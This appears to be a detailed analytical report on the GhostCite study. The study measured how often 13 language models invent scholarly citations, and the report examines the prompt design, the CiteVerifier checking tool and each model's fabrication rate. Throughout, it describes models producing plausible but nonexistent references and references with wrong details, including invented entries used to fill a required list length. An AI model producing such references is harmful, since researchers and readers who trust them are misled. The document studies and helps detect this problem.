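# The GhostCite study: measuring how often language models invent citations, and checking for invented ones

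## What the study found and what counts as a fabricated citation

GhostCite is a study of how often language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, invent scholarly references. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and then searched for the titles the models gave. They found no matching publication for 50.29% of the references overall. The share ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. It was 21.84% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The average across models also varied by field. It was 28.80% in computation and language, which studies how computers process human language, and 80.19% in digital libraries.

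This report uses "fabrication rate" for this share. Xu and colleagues call it the "hallucination rate", after the usual word for false statements that a model produces. They describe their rates as a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as estimates for ordinary use. Each model had to produce a list of references of a fixed length, whereas a researcher more often wants one or two references for an argument already partly written. The figures are also specific to models released between December 2024 and September 2025.

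Fifteen of the 17 authors work at Nankai University and two at Tsinghua University, both in China. They posted the first version on 6 February 2026 as a preprint, a manuscript put online before formal publication, and had revised it by May. The range of rates at which models invented citations, 14.23% to 94.93%, is the same in both versions. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cited the paper's survey and its counts from published papers in a 2026 article on AI search tools, but left out the models' rates. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), drew on other analyses of conference papers.

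The GhostCite study has three parts. One is the test of the 13 models, which the team calls its benchmark. In another, Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security, and confirmed at least one bad reference in 604 of them (1.07%). The third is a survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of whom admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. The team used CiteVerifier, an open-source program it wrote, to automate the searches for the benchmark and the published papers.

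### How a model writes a reference without looking anything up

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A bibliography entry suits this procedure unusually well because it has a rigid form, with surnames and initials, a year, a title, a journal or conference, page numbers, and often a DOI (the identifier that publishers and preprint repositories assign to a work). Within a given field, some surnames and title words are more common than others, and a few journals and conferences publish much of the work. The model fills each slot with something likely, given the slots before it, without consulting a catalog, so the entry looks just as neat whether or not the work exists. For a famous paper, the most likely continuation is often the true one, so the same procedure can also produce correct references.

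Naddaf and Quill examined the parts of one invented reference, which cites an article that does not exist. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", published in 2022 in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider does publish on single-session interventions, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. Some of the words in the title appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but leads to nothing. Almost every detail would look plausible at a glance to someone who knows the field.

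Expertise in AI is not much protection either. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who works on AI in medicine, told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that such systems make things up and checked the references, but missed one the chatbot had added to a work that did not exist. The journal's editor queried it.

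When search is working, the program first queries the web or a bibliographic index (a searchable database of publications) and retrieves records or pages. The model then writes its answer with that material available. Tay describes a stricter method that specialized academic tools can use. The program labels each retrieved record, for example R1 or R2, and the model puts only the label into its text. Ordinary code then checks each label against the set of retrieved records. If a label does not match, the code sends the draft back; otherwise, it adds the full references itself. Since the model never writes a title or an author list, it has little opportunity to invent one. The details differ from tool to tool, and the companies do not always publish them.

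Searching the open web gives less protection against invented references, because the web contains them too. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate a reference that matched no real publication. The answer was that the paper existed, and the source given was a journal's web page that cited the same nonexistent paper.

Half of the benchmark's conditions had an online search option switched on. But Xu and colleagues reached the models through an outside service, and they caution that its search option may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. The 14% to 95% range is therefore weak evidence about models with working search, and is more safely read as describing models that answer mostly from their training data.

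### Three ways a citation can fail

People use "fake citation" for several different things, and the differences decide what any given percentage means.

The plainest case of a fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. A paper at the 2022 USENIX Security conference cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", with no author listed, as a paper from OSDI 2021, a conference on operating systems. Xu and colleagues could not find it in Google Scholar or in DBLP, an index of computer science publications. They then checked the complete proceedings of OSDI 2021 and confirmed that it was not there.

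A reference that points to a real work but gets its details wrong is called an erroneous citation. For example, one paper at IJCAI 2021, an AI conference, cited Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Searches for that title returned nothing, but the team eventually found the actual paper, by the same two people and at the same conference, under the title "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a long subtitle. Someone had apparently abbreviated the title. A reader who searches for the abbreviated version may conclude that the paper was invented, though correcting the title would fix the reference.

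Some references are accurate in every detail but are attached to a claim that the cited work does not support. Tay calls this citation unfaithfulness and gives an example from the literature on academic "urban legends". Authors have asserted that most papers are never cited, and have misrepresented real papers to support that claim. Looking up the reference in an index cannot reveal the problem, because every field is correct. Someone has to read the cited work and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

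Models produce erroneous citations as well as fabricated ones. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, which had never published the work, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental article said the reference originated in a language model's suggestion. The journal corrected the reference in March.

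Xu and colleagues call a reference a ghost citation when an extensive search finds no trace of the cited work, whether a model or a person wrote the reference. The failed search is strong evidence that the work does not exist, but not proof. One of their examples is a 2018 article by "Zhao et al." on using thermal maps to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious alterations to a chip. A consistent group of researchers cites it, but the team found no copy anywhere, and the volume and page numbers do not match the journal's records for that year. The team guesses that such references may come from internal or restricted papers that outsiders cannot access. They still count this one as a ghost citation, but the evidence does not establish that it was fabricated.

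The benchmark uses an even narrower test. CiteVerifier searches for the title closest to the one in each reference and scores how well the two match. If no title is similar enough, the reference counts as invalid, and Xu and colleagues treat every invalid reference from a model as fabricated. The program does not compare authors, year or DOI. Heimdallr correctly fails this test. The Kenny and Keane reference also fails, although the paper is real, because its title is wrong. For the published papers, reviewers examined each flagged reference by hand and separated ghost citations from erroneous ones, so "invalid" there covers both kinds. The benchmark had far too many references for that, so the team checked only samples by hand.

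The error in the other direction is probably larger, because a reference with a genuine title passes even if the authors, year and DOI are all wrong. An experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025) gives some idea of how common such references might be. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked the 176 references. According to Naddaf and Quill, nearly 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. That means roughly 56% of all the references were faulty, whereas checking titles alone might have given a figure not far above 20%. GhostCite covered different models, tasks and subjects, so these proportions do not carry over to it. But they show why its rates cannot be read as the share of references with any mistake, and Xu and colleagues regard their counts as a probable lower bound.

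### Citation errors before language models

All three failures predate chatbots. J. H. Sweetland called bibliographic errors "a continuing problem" in the title of a 1989 article in *The Library Quarterly*. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copy the reference, including any mistakes, from someone else's list.

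Some researchers nonetheless distinguish AI-fabricated citations from older citation errors. In the interview with 林, Topaz said the older problems were mostly careless mistakes in references to real articles, such as a wrong page number or a misreported argument, whereas AI now generates references to articles that do not exist. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, made a similar distinction when he told Naddaf and Quill that fabricated citations are "a whole different problem" from the inaccuracies of earlier years.

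That contrast describes what was typical, but untraceable references also existed before ChatGPT. The nonexistent paper that Tay asked ChatGPT about had 43 citations in Google Scholar, some of them in articles dated 2019 and 2021. A person can produce such a reference by misremembering a title or combining two similar papers, and Google Scholar's design then helps it spread. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create a stub entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". Another author can then mistake the stub for a record of a real paper and cite it, which raises its citation count and makes it look more credible to later authors. The stubs are useful because many works that exist only in print have no other entry, but a stub for a real work looks the same as a stub for a nonexistent one.

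Tay concedes that the articles citing this paper come from very poor outlets, so even their dates may be wrong. The Heimdallr reference is better evidence because it appeared at an established security conference in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reference that nobody can trace is therefore a reason to ask the author where it came from, but it does not by itself prove that a language model wrote it.

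## Choosing the models and asking them for references

Xu and colleagues sent every model the same set of requests through OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers many companies' models through one programming interface. Their 40 fields were computer science subject classes from the preprint repository arXiv, such as Databases and Robotics. Each request named a class and asked for 10, 20 or 30 references. For half of the requests, the team turned on both online search and chain-of-thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Because the two always changed together, the benchmark cannot separate their effects.

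The team requested 120 references from each model for every combination of class, list length and setting. That took 12 requests for lists of 10, six for lists of 20, or four for lists of 30. Across the three lengths and two settings, each model received 44 requests per class, or 1,760 for all 40 classes. Many of these were repeats, since there were only 240 different combinations of class, length and setting. The benchmark cost about $800, or about a fifth of a cent per reference, so other groups could afford to run it again.

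### The models behind the short labels

The study reports its results under short labels, some of which hide which model the team actually tested.

| Label | Model tested | Company | Released | Readable references (28,800 requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 28,800 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 27,973 |
| ERNIE | ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | Baidu | June 2025 | 27,332 |
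| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | June 2025 | 27,102 |
| GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 27,835 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 28,366 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | xAI | September 2025 | 28,627 |
| Hunyuan | Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | Tencent | June 2025 | 16,094 |
| Kimi | Kimi-K2-0905 | Moonshot AI | September 2025 | 24,955 |
| Llama 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 27,925 |
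| Phi-4 | Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 27,164 |
| Qwen-3 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 28,546 |
| Seed | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ByteDance | April 2025 | 11,090 |

The label "Claude 4" refers to Claude Sonnet 4, although Anthropic released a larger model, Claude Opus 4, on the same day. "Seed", the name of ByteDance's research division, refers to UI-TARS-1.5-7B. ByteDance built this model to operate computer programs from screenshots by choosing where to click and what to type, not to recall scholarly literature.

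UI-TARS is also the smallest of the 13. The "7B" in its name stands for 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Phi-4 has 14 billion. Baidu's ERNIE model has 21 billion but uses only about 3 billion of them for each piece of text. This design, called mixture of experts, saves computing power. On its page for *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct*, Tencent lists 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and recommends the model especially for "resource-constrained environments". DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

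The choice of models does not support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that companies differ widely in how well their models produce references. They call all 13 models "state-of-the-art", but the four small models have four of the five highest fabrication rates. The other belongs to Grok 4 Fast, which xAI offers as a quicker and cheaper alternative to Grok 4. A model has to store a lot to reproduce thousands of exact titles, and small models can store less. Size does not explain everything, since Hunyuan is the largest of the four and did worst, at 95%. But Tencent designed it to run cheaply, and a larger Tencent model might have done much better. The comparison is fair enough for someone choosing among these 13 models, because all of them received the same requests.

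### The wording of the prompt

The prompt gives the model the role of a senior academic research assistant and asks it to use its own knowledge to list a number of references in the field related to an example paper. Requests with search switched on also included the instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge, which may have discouraged a model from searching.

The team asked for answers in JSON, which puts each piece of data in a named field, so that a program could extract the titles. Each reference had to include the authors, title, journal or conference, and year. The model could enter "null" for a missing link or DOI and "unknown" for an unclear type of publication, but it had no permitted way to indicate that it had no other paper to cite.

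The prompt contains three instructions to return "exactly" the requested number of references, one of which adds that the list must not be empty. It also bans explanations, apologies and any other text outside the JSON. These rules make the answers easy to process, but they leave no place for a warning that some entries are guesses.

Another instruction is to provide "realistic and credible references", which an invented reference can also be. The prompt includes no instruction that the works must exist or that the model should leave out doubtful ones. Most people asking for academic references would assume that the works must exist, and a model may well interpret the request the same way. But explicitly requesting only real publications would have been a stricter test of whether models fabricate references against instructions.

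### The ban on giving fewer references

Suppose a model can recall only six real papers on a topic. If it may stop when it runs out, it lists those six and invents nothing. If it must list 10 and has no catalog to search, it fills the other four places with plausible text, and the fabrication rate is 40%. The same model would have a rate of 70% on a list of 20 and 80% on a list of 30. In general, a model that can recall *k* real papers and must list a larger number *N* would have a fabrication rate of 1 − *k*/*N*, provided it lists all *k*.

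The results do not follow this curve. Averaged over the models, the fabrication rate was 53.25% for lists of 10, 53.05% for 20 and 53.72% for 30. GPT-5's rate changed most, rising from 44.07% at 10 references to 59.95% at 20, then falling slightly at 30. Most models evidently do not give all the real references they can before inventing others. They mix real and invented references even in short lists, which suggests that allowing them to stop early would not have prevented every fabrication.

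The ban on giving fewer references than requested applied to every request, so we don't know how many fabrications lifting it would have prevented. To find out, someone would have to resend the same requests with an added sentence such as "If you know of only six, give six." They would need to measure both the share of references that were fabricated and the number that were real, because a model that always returned an empty list would look perfect on the fabrication rate alone.

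The two prompts could rank the same models differently. Suppose abstention is allowed, and model A returns 30 references, 24 of them real, while model B stops after six, all real. A's fabrication rate is then 20% and B's is zero. Under the GhostCite prompt, B must add 24 more references, and if it invents them all, its rate is 80%. A researcher who checks every reference might reasonably prefer A, which supplies four times as many real papers, but B is much safer for someone who pastes references in unchecked. The GhostCite prompt tests how many real references a model can produce on demand, while a prompt that allowed abstention would also test how well the model avoids giving references it would have to guess.

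Xu and colleagues sensibly fixed the number of references so that each model had a similar number of chances to fail and none could improve its score by listing only a few famous papers. People also ask chatbots for a set number of references, but they usually don't forbid the chatbot to add a warning. In the benchmark, a model that put a warning or a refusal outside the JSON risked making its answer unreadable. The team left unreadable answers out of the fabrication rates, so an honest refusal could earn no credit.

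Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the 28,800 references the team had requested, and all of its answers were readable. However, CiteVerifier found no match for more than a fifth of the references.

### Example papers that came back as references

Each request included an example paper to steer the model toward a topic, and the prompt did not forbid the model from listing that paper. If the model listed it, CiteVerifier would find the title and count the reference as valid, even though the model had only copied it from the request.

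The published results strongly suggest that this happened. Xu and colleagues list the valid title that the models gave most often in each of the 40 classes. In Information Theory, it is Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded the field in 1948. In Networking and Internet Architecture, it is "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm", by Liang, Madoery and colleagues (2025), which appeared 138 times and made up 5.97% of the valid references in its class. Liang and colleagues posted the paper on 2 September 2025, after ten of the 13 models had come out, so those ten could not have learned the title in training.

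The most frequent valid title in the programming languages class, with 168 appearances, is *Dato* (2025), about a language for programming specialized chips. It also dates from September 2025. Only three of the models, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi and Qwen3-Max, came out that month, and together they received 132 requests in the class. If no answer listed the paper twice, older models must have supplied at least 36 of the appearances. A working search could have led them to the paper, but would hardly explain why a new preprint came up more often than any established work in the field.

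September 2025 papers lead six other classes. *FCT O-RAN* (2025), on a private 5G network at the Singapore Institute of Technology, appeared 148 times under Emerging Technologies. The models gave *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) 141 times in Software Engineering and *LLM-Guided Semantic Relational Reasoning for Multimodal Intent Recognition* (2025) 134 times in Multimedia. *AttenTrack*, by Lin and Liu (2025), which infers how attentive phone users are from their reactions to notifications, appeared 130 times under Human-Computer Interaction. *Optimal Parallel Scheduling under Concave Speedup Functions* (2025) leads the Performance class with 122 appearances.

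The strangest case is in Computational Engineering, Finance, and Science. The models' most frequent valid reference there, with 103 appearances, was *A continuum multi-species biofilm model with a novel interaction scheme* (Klempt, Geisler and colleagues, 2025), which models how films of microorganisms grow. It is very unlikely that 13 models would independently cite this paper more often than any textbook in the class.

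Xu and colleagues attribute the most frequent valid titles to the models' memory of their training data. That explanation works for Shannon's paper but not for these eight. Other details in the study fit copying better. The team consulted arXiv's list of classes on 24 September 2025, when all eight papers were new and would have been easy to pick as examples. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave in the Artificial Intelligence class was invalid, and the team found that the model had pieced most of them together from the example papers. The study counted Grok's altered titles as fabrications but would have accepted exact copies as valid.

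We can still only infer which example papers the team put into its prompts. The documentation for CiteVerifier describes how to look up titles but does not list those papers.

Copying makes the models look slightly more reliable than they are. The eight titles account for 1,084 of the 164,933 valid references (about 0.7%), and leaving them out would raise the overall fabrication rate from 50.29% to 50.46%. Models may also have copied example papers in the other 32 classes, where an older title would not stand out. If each class had one example paper, that paper can't have appeared more often than the class's most frequent title. The most frequent titles in the 40 classes appeared 6,431 times in total, so leaving out every copy would raise the overall rate to about 51.3% at most.

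Individual results are more sensitive to copied examples. Without the satellite paper, the fabrication rate in networking would be about one percentage point higher. Hunyuan gave only about 800 valid references in about 1,100 readable answers, so copying one example per answer could in principle account for all of them. DeepSeek gave far more valid references, so the same amount of copying would change its rate by only about one percentage point.

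The example papers probably had a larger influence on the topics of the references. arXiv's General Literature class covers surveys, biographies and other general writing about computing, yet the models' most frequent valid reference there was "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models", a technical paper on generating images. In Discrete Mathematics it was a paper on polyphase codes, a specialized topic in signal design. The most likely explanation is that the example papers were about image generation and signal codes. Asking for references related to one paper is a narrower task than asking for references in a field, and some papers have much better-known related work than others, so part of the difference between fields may come from the choice of example.

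### How many references came back

The design implies 13 × 40 × 3 × 2 × 120 = 374,400 references from 22,880 requests. Xu and colleagues report 375,440 references from 22,800 requests. Both differences are well under 1% and look like slips in copying. The design calls for 28,800 references per model, exactly the number Claude Sonnet 4 returned, but the reported total equals 13 × 28,880. The study's 20,653 readable answers also support the figure of 22,880 requests, because the models' shares of readable answers average 90.27%, and 90.27% of 22,880 is about 20,653.

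Those answers contained 331,809 references, or 88.6% of the 374,400. Hunyuan and UI-TARS together account for 30,416 of the missing references, or 71%. Only 62.90% of Hunyuan's answers and 48.75% of UI-TARS's were in usable JSON.

The readable answers from UI-TARS are not a representative sample of its output. They contained about 13 references on average, fewer than the roughly 16 requested. Either its longer lists were unreadable more often, or it sometimes returned fewer references than requested. Its rates with the search and reasoning options on and off also imply that roughly 85% of its readable references came from requests with the options off. Its fabrication rate of 78.64% is therefore based on fewer than half of its answers, and mainly reflects its performance with the options off.

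## Deciding whether a cited work exists: how CiteVerifier works

CiteVerifier had to look up 331,809 readable references from the models and another 2.2 million from the conference papers. To keep the cost down, Xu and colleagues designed it to try the cheapest and most reliable sources first, and broader ones only when those fail.

### One reference from start to finish

CiteVerifier flags a reference only after every search for it has failed. One example is the nonexistent Heimdallr paper, cited at USENIX Security in 2022.

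The program starts with the PDF of the citing paper. GROBID, an open-source machine-learning tool for extracting the structure of scholarly documents, finds the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year and other fields. This step can damage the title of a valid reference, because citation styles vary, titles break across lines, and text extraction sometimes drops spaces or misreads letters. The benchmark avoided most of these problems because the models had to put each title in a separate field.

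CiteVerifier then looks for the title in its cache, a local database of earlier results. Well-known papers appear in many reference lists, so the cache saves the program from repeated searches. If the cache has no match, the program searches a copy of DBLP on the team's computer. DBLP's operators publish the whole index as a file, so these searches are fast and free. Heimdallr is not in DBLP, although a paper from OSDI 2021 should be.

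CiteVerifier's third source is Google Scholar, which covers all disciplines. Google provides no official way for programs to search it, so the team paid ScrapingDog, a company that runs the searches and returns the results in a form that software can read. If Scholar has no close enough match, CiteVerifier runs an ordinary Google search through the same company, which can find technical reports, very recent preprints and other works that the indexes lack.

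If every search fails, GROBID may have extracted the title incorrectly. CiteVerifier therefore sends the raw text of the reference to Qwen3-Flash, a language model from Alibaba, to extract the fields again, and then repeats the searches. This lets it find real references whose titles were garbled, but there is a small risk that the language model will change an invented title into a real one. The result may also vary between runs. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detector* that the model in their own checking program sometimes splits the same reference differently on different runs.

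Heimdallr failed all of these searches, so CiteVerifier labeled it invalid and a person then looked for it.

The released version of CiteVerifier works somewhat differently. According to its *Development Guide*, it searches DBLP before the cache, and it skips Google Scholar, the web search and the language model unless the user switches them on. With the default settings it would fail to confirm most of the real references in a biology paper, because DBLP covers computer science. The guide also warns that a cache lookup can return the wrong work, because it retrieves any stored title that contains the cited one. The program still compares the two titles before it accepts a match.

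### Scoring a title

Each search returns candidate works, and CiteVerifier uses the Levenshtein distance to decide whether any of their titles is close enough to the cited one. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other.

Three changes mean a lot in a title of ten characters and very little in a title of 100. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the longer title:

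similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ number of characters in the longer title)

Identical titles score 1, and titles with nothing in common score 0. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, gives this formula as a percentage. Xu and colleagues name the distance and the threshold but do not say how they scale the distance, so the examples here assume the usual scaling. CiteVerifier first standardizes the titles so that trivial formatting differences do not affect the score, then keeps the highest score among the candidates. It labels the reference valid if that score is above 0.9 and invalid otherwise.

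Suppose someone cites "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attenton Is All You Need". The correct title has 25 characters, counting spaces, and inserting one letter fixes the mistake. The similarity is therefore 1 − 1/25 = 0.96, and the reference correctly passes. Short titles leave little room for error, though. With three wrong letters, the score would be 0.88 and the program would reject the reference, even if any researcher in the field could tell which paper it meant.

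Now suppose a model invents a paper called "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Chemistry Tasks". The real paper it resembles has "NLP" (natural language processing) in place of "Chemistry". Turning "NLP" into "Chemistry" takes three replacements and six insertions, so the distance is 9. The longer title, the invented one, has 70 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 9/70 = 0.87, and CiteVerifier correctly rejects the citation.

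If the model had written "Music" instead of "Chemistry", the distance would be 5, the longer title would have 66 characters, and the score would be 0.92. The program would accept the invented music paper as the real one on language processing. Xu and colleagues describe 0.9 as allowing a difference of roughly one or two words in a long title, but those can be the words that identify the paper's subject.

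### The evidence for a threshold of 0.9

To justify the threshold, the team compared the scores of references in published papers with those of references generated by models. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, while 50.3% of the generated ones did.

The 0.4% is the more useful figure. Nearly all references in published papers are to real works, so it shows that the program seldom rejects a real reference of the kind researchers write. Most scores in this set are close to 1, and Xu and colleagues attribute the small shortfalls mainly to misread characters, hyphens and typing errors. However, elsewhere in the study CiteVerifier flagged only about 0.12% of the references in the conference papers (2,530 of 2,199,409). Perhaps the team took the scores for the comparison before the last search steps had found matches for some of the references.

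The 50.3% is the benchmark's overall fabrication rate, rounded, so it cannot independently confirm the threshold. It shows that models' references look very different from those in published papers, but the threshold could still be somewhat too strict or too lenient. The scores of the models' references are also spread out, with no gap around 0.9 between invented and real titles, so a different threshold would have given somewhat different fabrication rates. İlter treated a similarity of 85% or more as valid, and the invented chemistry paper would have passed by that rule too.

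A diagram in the first version of the GhostCite preprint gives borderline titles a class of their own. It sorts references into "valid", "suspicious" and "invalid", and a person reviews the suspicious ones. But the text of the same version describes only the valid and invalid classes, and the results use only those two.

The missing class makes little difference for the published papers, because people reviewed every reference the program flagged. In the benchmark, a title that scored 0.89 counted as fabricated, just like one that scored 0.2, and people checked it only if it fell into a sample.

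### Checking the labels by hand

The team manually checked a random sample of 400 benchmark references that CiteVerifier had labeled valid and another 400 that it had labeled invalid. All 400 "valid" labels were correct, as were 392 of the 400 "invalid" labels (98%).

The other eight references were to real works. Four were to sources other than papers, three to works that the indexes cover poorly, and one to a work from outside the field. With a sample of this size, the true share of wrong flags is probably between 1% and 4%. If it is 2%, correcting for it lowers the overall fabrication rate from 50.3% to 49.3%, so wrong flags can't explain the high rate.

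None of the eight was a real paper with a slightly wrong title. Models do produce such references, so either the sample contained none or the reviewers, like the program, counted them as invalid.

The perfect score for the "valid" labels evidently means only that the GhostCite reviewers confirmed that a work with each cited title existed, which is all that CiteVerifier claims to establish. If they had also compared every author, year and DOI, they would almost certainly have found mistakes in some of the 400 references, as Linardon's team did in GPT-4o's references to real works.

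### What a title search misses

CiteVerifier gives a perfect score to a citation that has a real title but invented authors. Neralla and colleagues, who built a different checker at Johns Hopkins University, have some of the best evidence on how common this combination is. They tested their checker on 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found and confirmed in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. The checker compares each citation with the closest real paper and scores the title and authors separately, from 0 to 100.

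In 28 of the citations, the titles scored 93.6 on average but the authors only 8.1. A reader who searched for one of these titles would usually find a real paper and might well check no further. Another six had title scores averaging 98.8.

A checker relying on titles alone, with a threshold of 90, would probably have accepted about a third of the 100 citations, perhaps somewhat more, because the other 66 titles scored only 45.9 on average. Neralla and colleagues conclude that it would accept most of them, which is a stronger claim than their averages support. These citations had also survived peer review, and may have been more convincing than what models typically produce when asked for a list. The proportion therefore can't be applied to the benchmark, though a title-only checker would have the same weakness there.

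*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research papers on computing education, describes the same pattern. The audit set aside 225 references for closer inspection, typically because the title belonged to a real publication but the authors did not match. These references were not necessarily fabricated, since a careless person can also get an author list wrong. CiteVerifier would not have flagged most of them.

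The check is also weak on very general titles. In the digital libraries class, the valid title that models gave most often was "Digital Libraries", which appeared 96 times. Several works have that title, so a reference to it can pass no matter which authors and year the model gives.

Searching more widely can also lead the program to accept an invented reference that is already in circulation. It may find a Google Scholar stub or a web page that cites the reference, and mistake that for the work itself. This is less of a problem for new inventions, and most of those in the benchmark were presumably new.

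### What it wrongly flags

A failed search can also mean that a real work is hard to find. Theses, internal reports and old workshop papers may exist only in a library or on one university's website. The program was built to find academic titles, so it also works poorly on references to websites and software, which are acceptable sources in many papers.

A shortened title, like the one in the Kenny and Keane reference, can score very low. The full title of the GhostCite preprint, including its subtitle, has 90 characters. A reference that gave the title as just "GhostCite" would leave out 81 of them, and the similarity would be 0.10. CiteVerifier would reject that reference unless the search found another record with the short title.

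Damaged text can cause many false flags. İlter checked 5,514 references from 50 survey papers and could not match 939 (17.0%) to any work. İlter calls these "phantoms" but attributes 737 of them (78.5%) to errors in extracting text from the PDFs. Without those, the share falls to 3.7%. This split is rough because İlter counted a reference as an extraction error if its best match scored between 25% and 50%, and an invented title can easily score in that range too. This shows why CiteVerifier extracts a title a second time if the first attempt finds no match, and why the percentage of references a program flags is a poor estimate of the percentage that are fabricated.

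### Why most flags on published papers were wrong

When CiteVerifier flagged a reference from a model, it was right 98% of the time. In the published papers, it flagged 2,530 references, and reviewers confirmed only 739 of them (29.2%) as invalid, counting both ghost and erroneous citations. Another 1,301 were real academic works that the reviewers could find with enough effort, and 490 were websites, code repositories and other nonacademic sources.

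The program was less likely to flag a real reference in published papers than in the models' answers. Its results on published papers look much worse because a smaller share of the references there were invalid. The table converts the results to 10,000 references of each kind, using the hand check to estimate how many flags were right in the benchmark. Its last row is hypothetical.

| 10,000 references from | Invalid references that the program flags | Real references that the program flags | Share of flags that are right |
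|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 4,928 | 101 | 98% |
| Published papers | 3.4 | 8.1 | 29.2% |
| Published papers, with false flags as common as in models' answers | 3.4 | 198 | 1.7% |

About half of the models' references were fabricated. CiteVerifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the real ones, producing 101 false flags compared with nearly 5,000 correct ones. In the published papers, it wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of the real references. But almost all of the 10,000 references there were real, so its eight false flags were more than twice the number of correct ones.

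The last row shows how the rarity of invented citations alone lowers the share of flags that are right. If CiteVerifier had wrongly flagged 2% of the real references in the published papers, as it did in the models' answers, fewer than one flag in 50 would have been right. It did much better than that, perhaps because the papers came from a few well-indexed areas of research while the benchmark covered 40 classes. Still, a conference that automatically rejected papers because of these flags would mostly punish authors for citing real works.

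The same effect occurs within the benchmark, because the 98% averages over models with very different fabrication rates. If every model's real references had the same 2% chance of being falsely flagged, almost all of Hunyuan's flags would be right, because few of its references were real. DeepSeek's references were mostly real, so about 12% of its flags would be wrong, and its fabrication rate would be about 12.5% instead of 14.2%. This is only an illustration, since the hand check did not measure each model separately, but it suggests that false flags inflate the lowest rates most.

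Because invalid references are rare, it is also hard to tell how many the program missed. For the published papers, the team checked 400 references that had passed and found nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that CiteVerifier catches most invalid citations. But at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 0.75% of the references that passed could still be invalid. Roughly 2.2 million passed, so that would be about 16,000 invalid references, more than 20 times as many as the reviewers confirmed.

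The same clean result from 400 references is much stronger evidence in the benchmark than in the published papers. Even if CiteVerifier wrongly passed 0.75% of the benchmark references it accepted, that would be about 1,200 references, compared with some 164,000 that it correctly flagged. It therefore missed very few of the models' references to titles that do not exist. To get equally strong evidence for the published papers, the team would have to check tens of thousands of references that passed, or plant known fabrications in reference lists and count how many the program catches.

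## Calculating the rates and comparing the models

Once CiteVerifier had labeled every readable reference valid or invalid, Xu and colleagues calculated the fabrication rate with one division:

fabrication rate = invalid references ÷ (valid references + invalid references)

For all 13 models together, that is 166,876 ÷ 331,809, or 50.29%. The denominator contains only readable references.

In the table below, the margin is the distance from the rate to either end of its 95% confidence interval. DeepSeek's interval, for example, runs from 12.58% to 15.88%. The last column is calculated from the study's figures, and Xu and colleagues did not publish it. Each value is the model's number of readable references times the share that were valid, divided by the 28,800 references the team requested.

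| Model | Well-formed answers | Readable references | Fabrication rate | Margin (points) | Valid references as a share of those requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97.67% | 27,973 | 14.23% | ±1.65 | 83.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 97.22% | 27,835 | 21.25% | ±1.94 | 76.1% |
| Claude 4 | 100.00% | 28,800 | 21.84% | ±1.93 | 78.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 99.38% | 28,546 | 23.52% | ±1.99 | 75.8% |
| Kimi | 89.09% | 24,955 | 41.86% | ±2.44 | 50.4% |
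| Llama 4 | 97.33% | 27,925 | 45.84% | ±2.36 | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.90% | 28,366 | 50.92% | ±2.36 | 48.3% |
| Gemini | 95.80% | 27,102 | 59.47% | ±2.34 | 38.1% |
| ERNIE | 95.06% | 27,332 | 71.90% | ±2.15 | 26.7% |
| Seed | 48.75% | 11,090 | 78.64% | ±2.74 | 8.2% |
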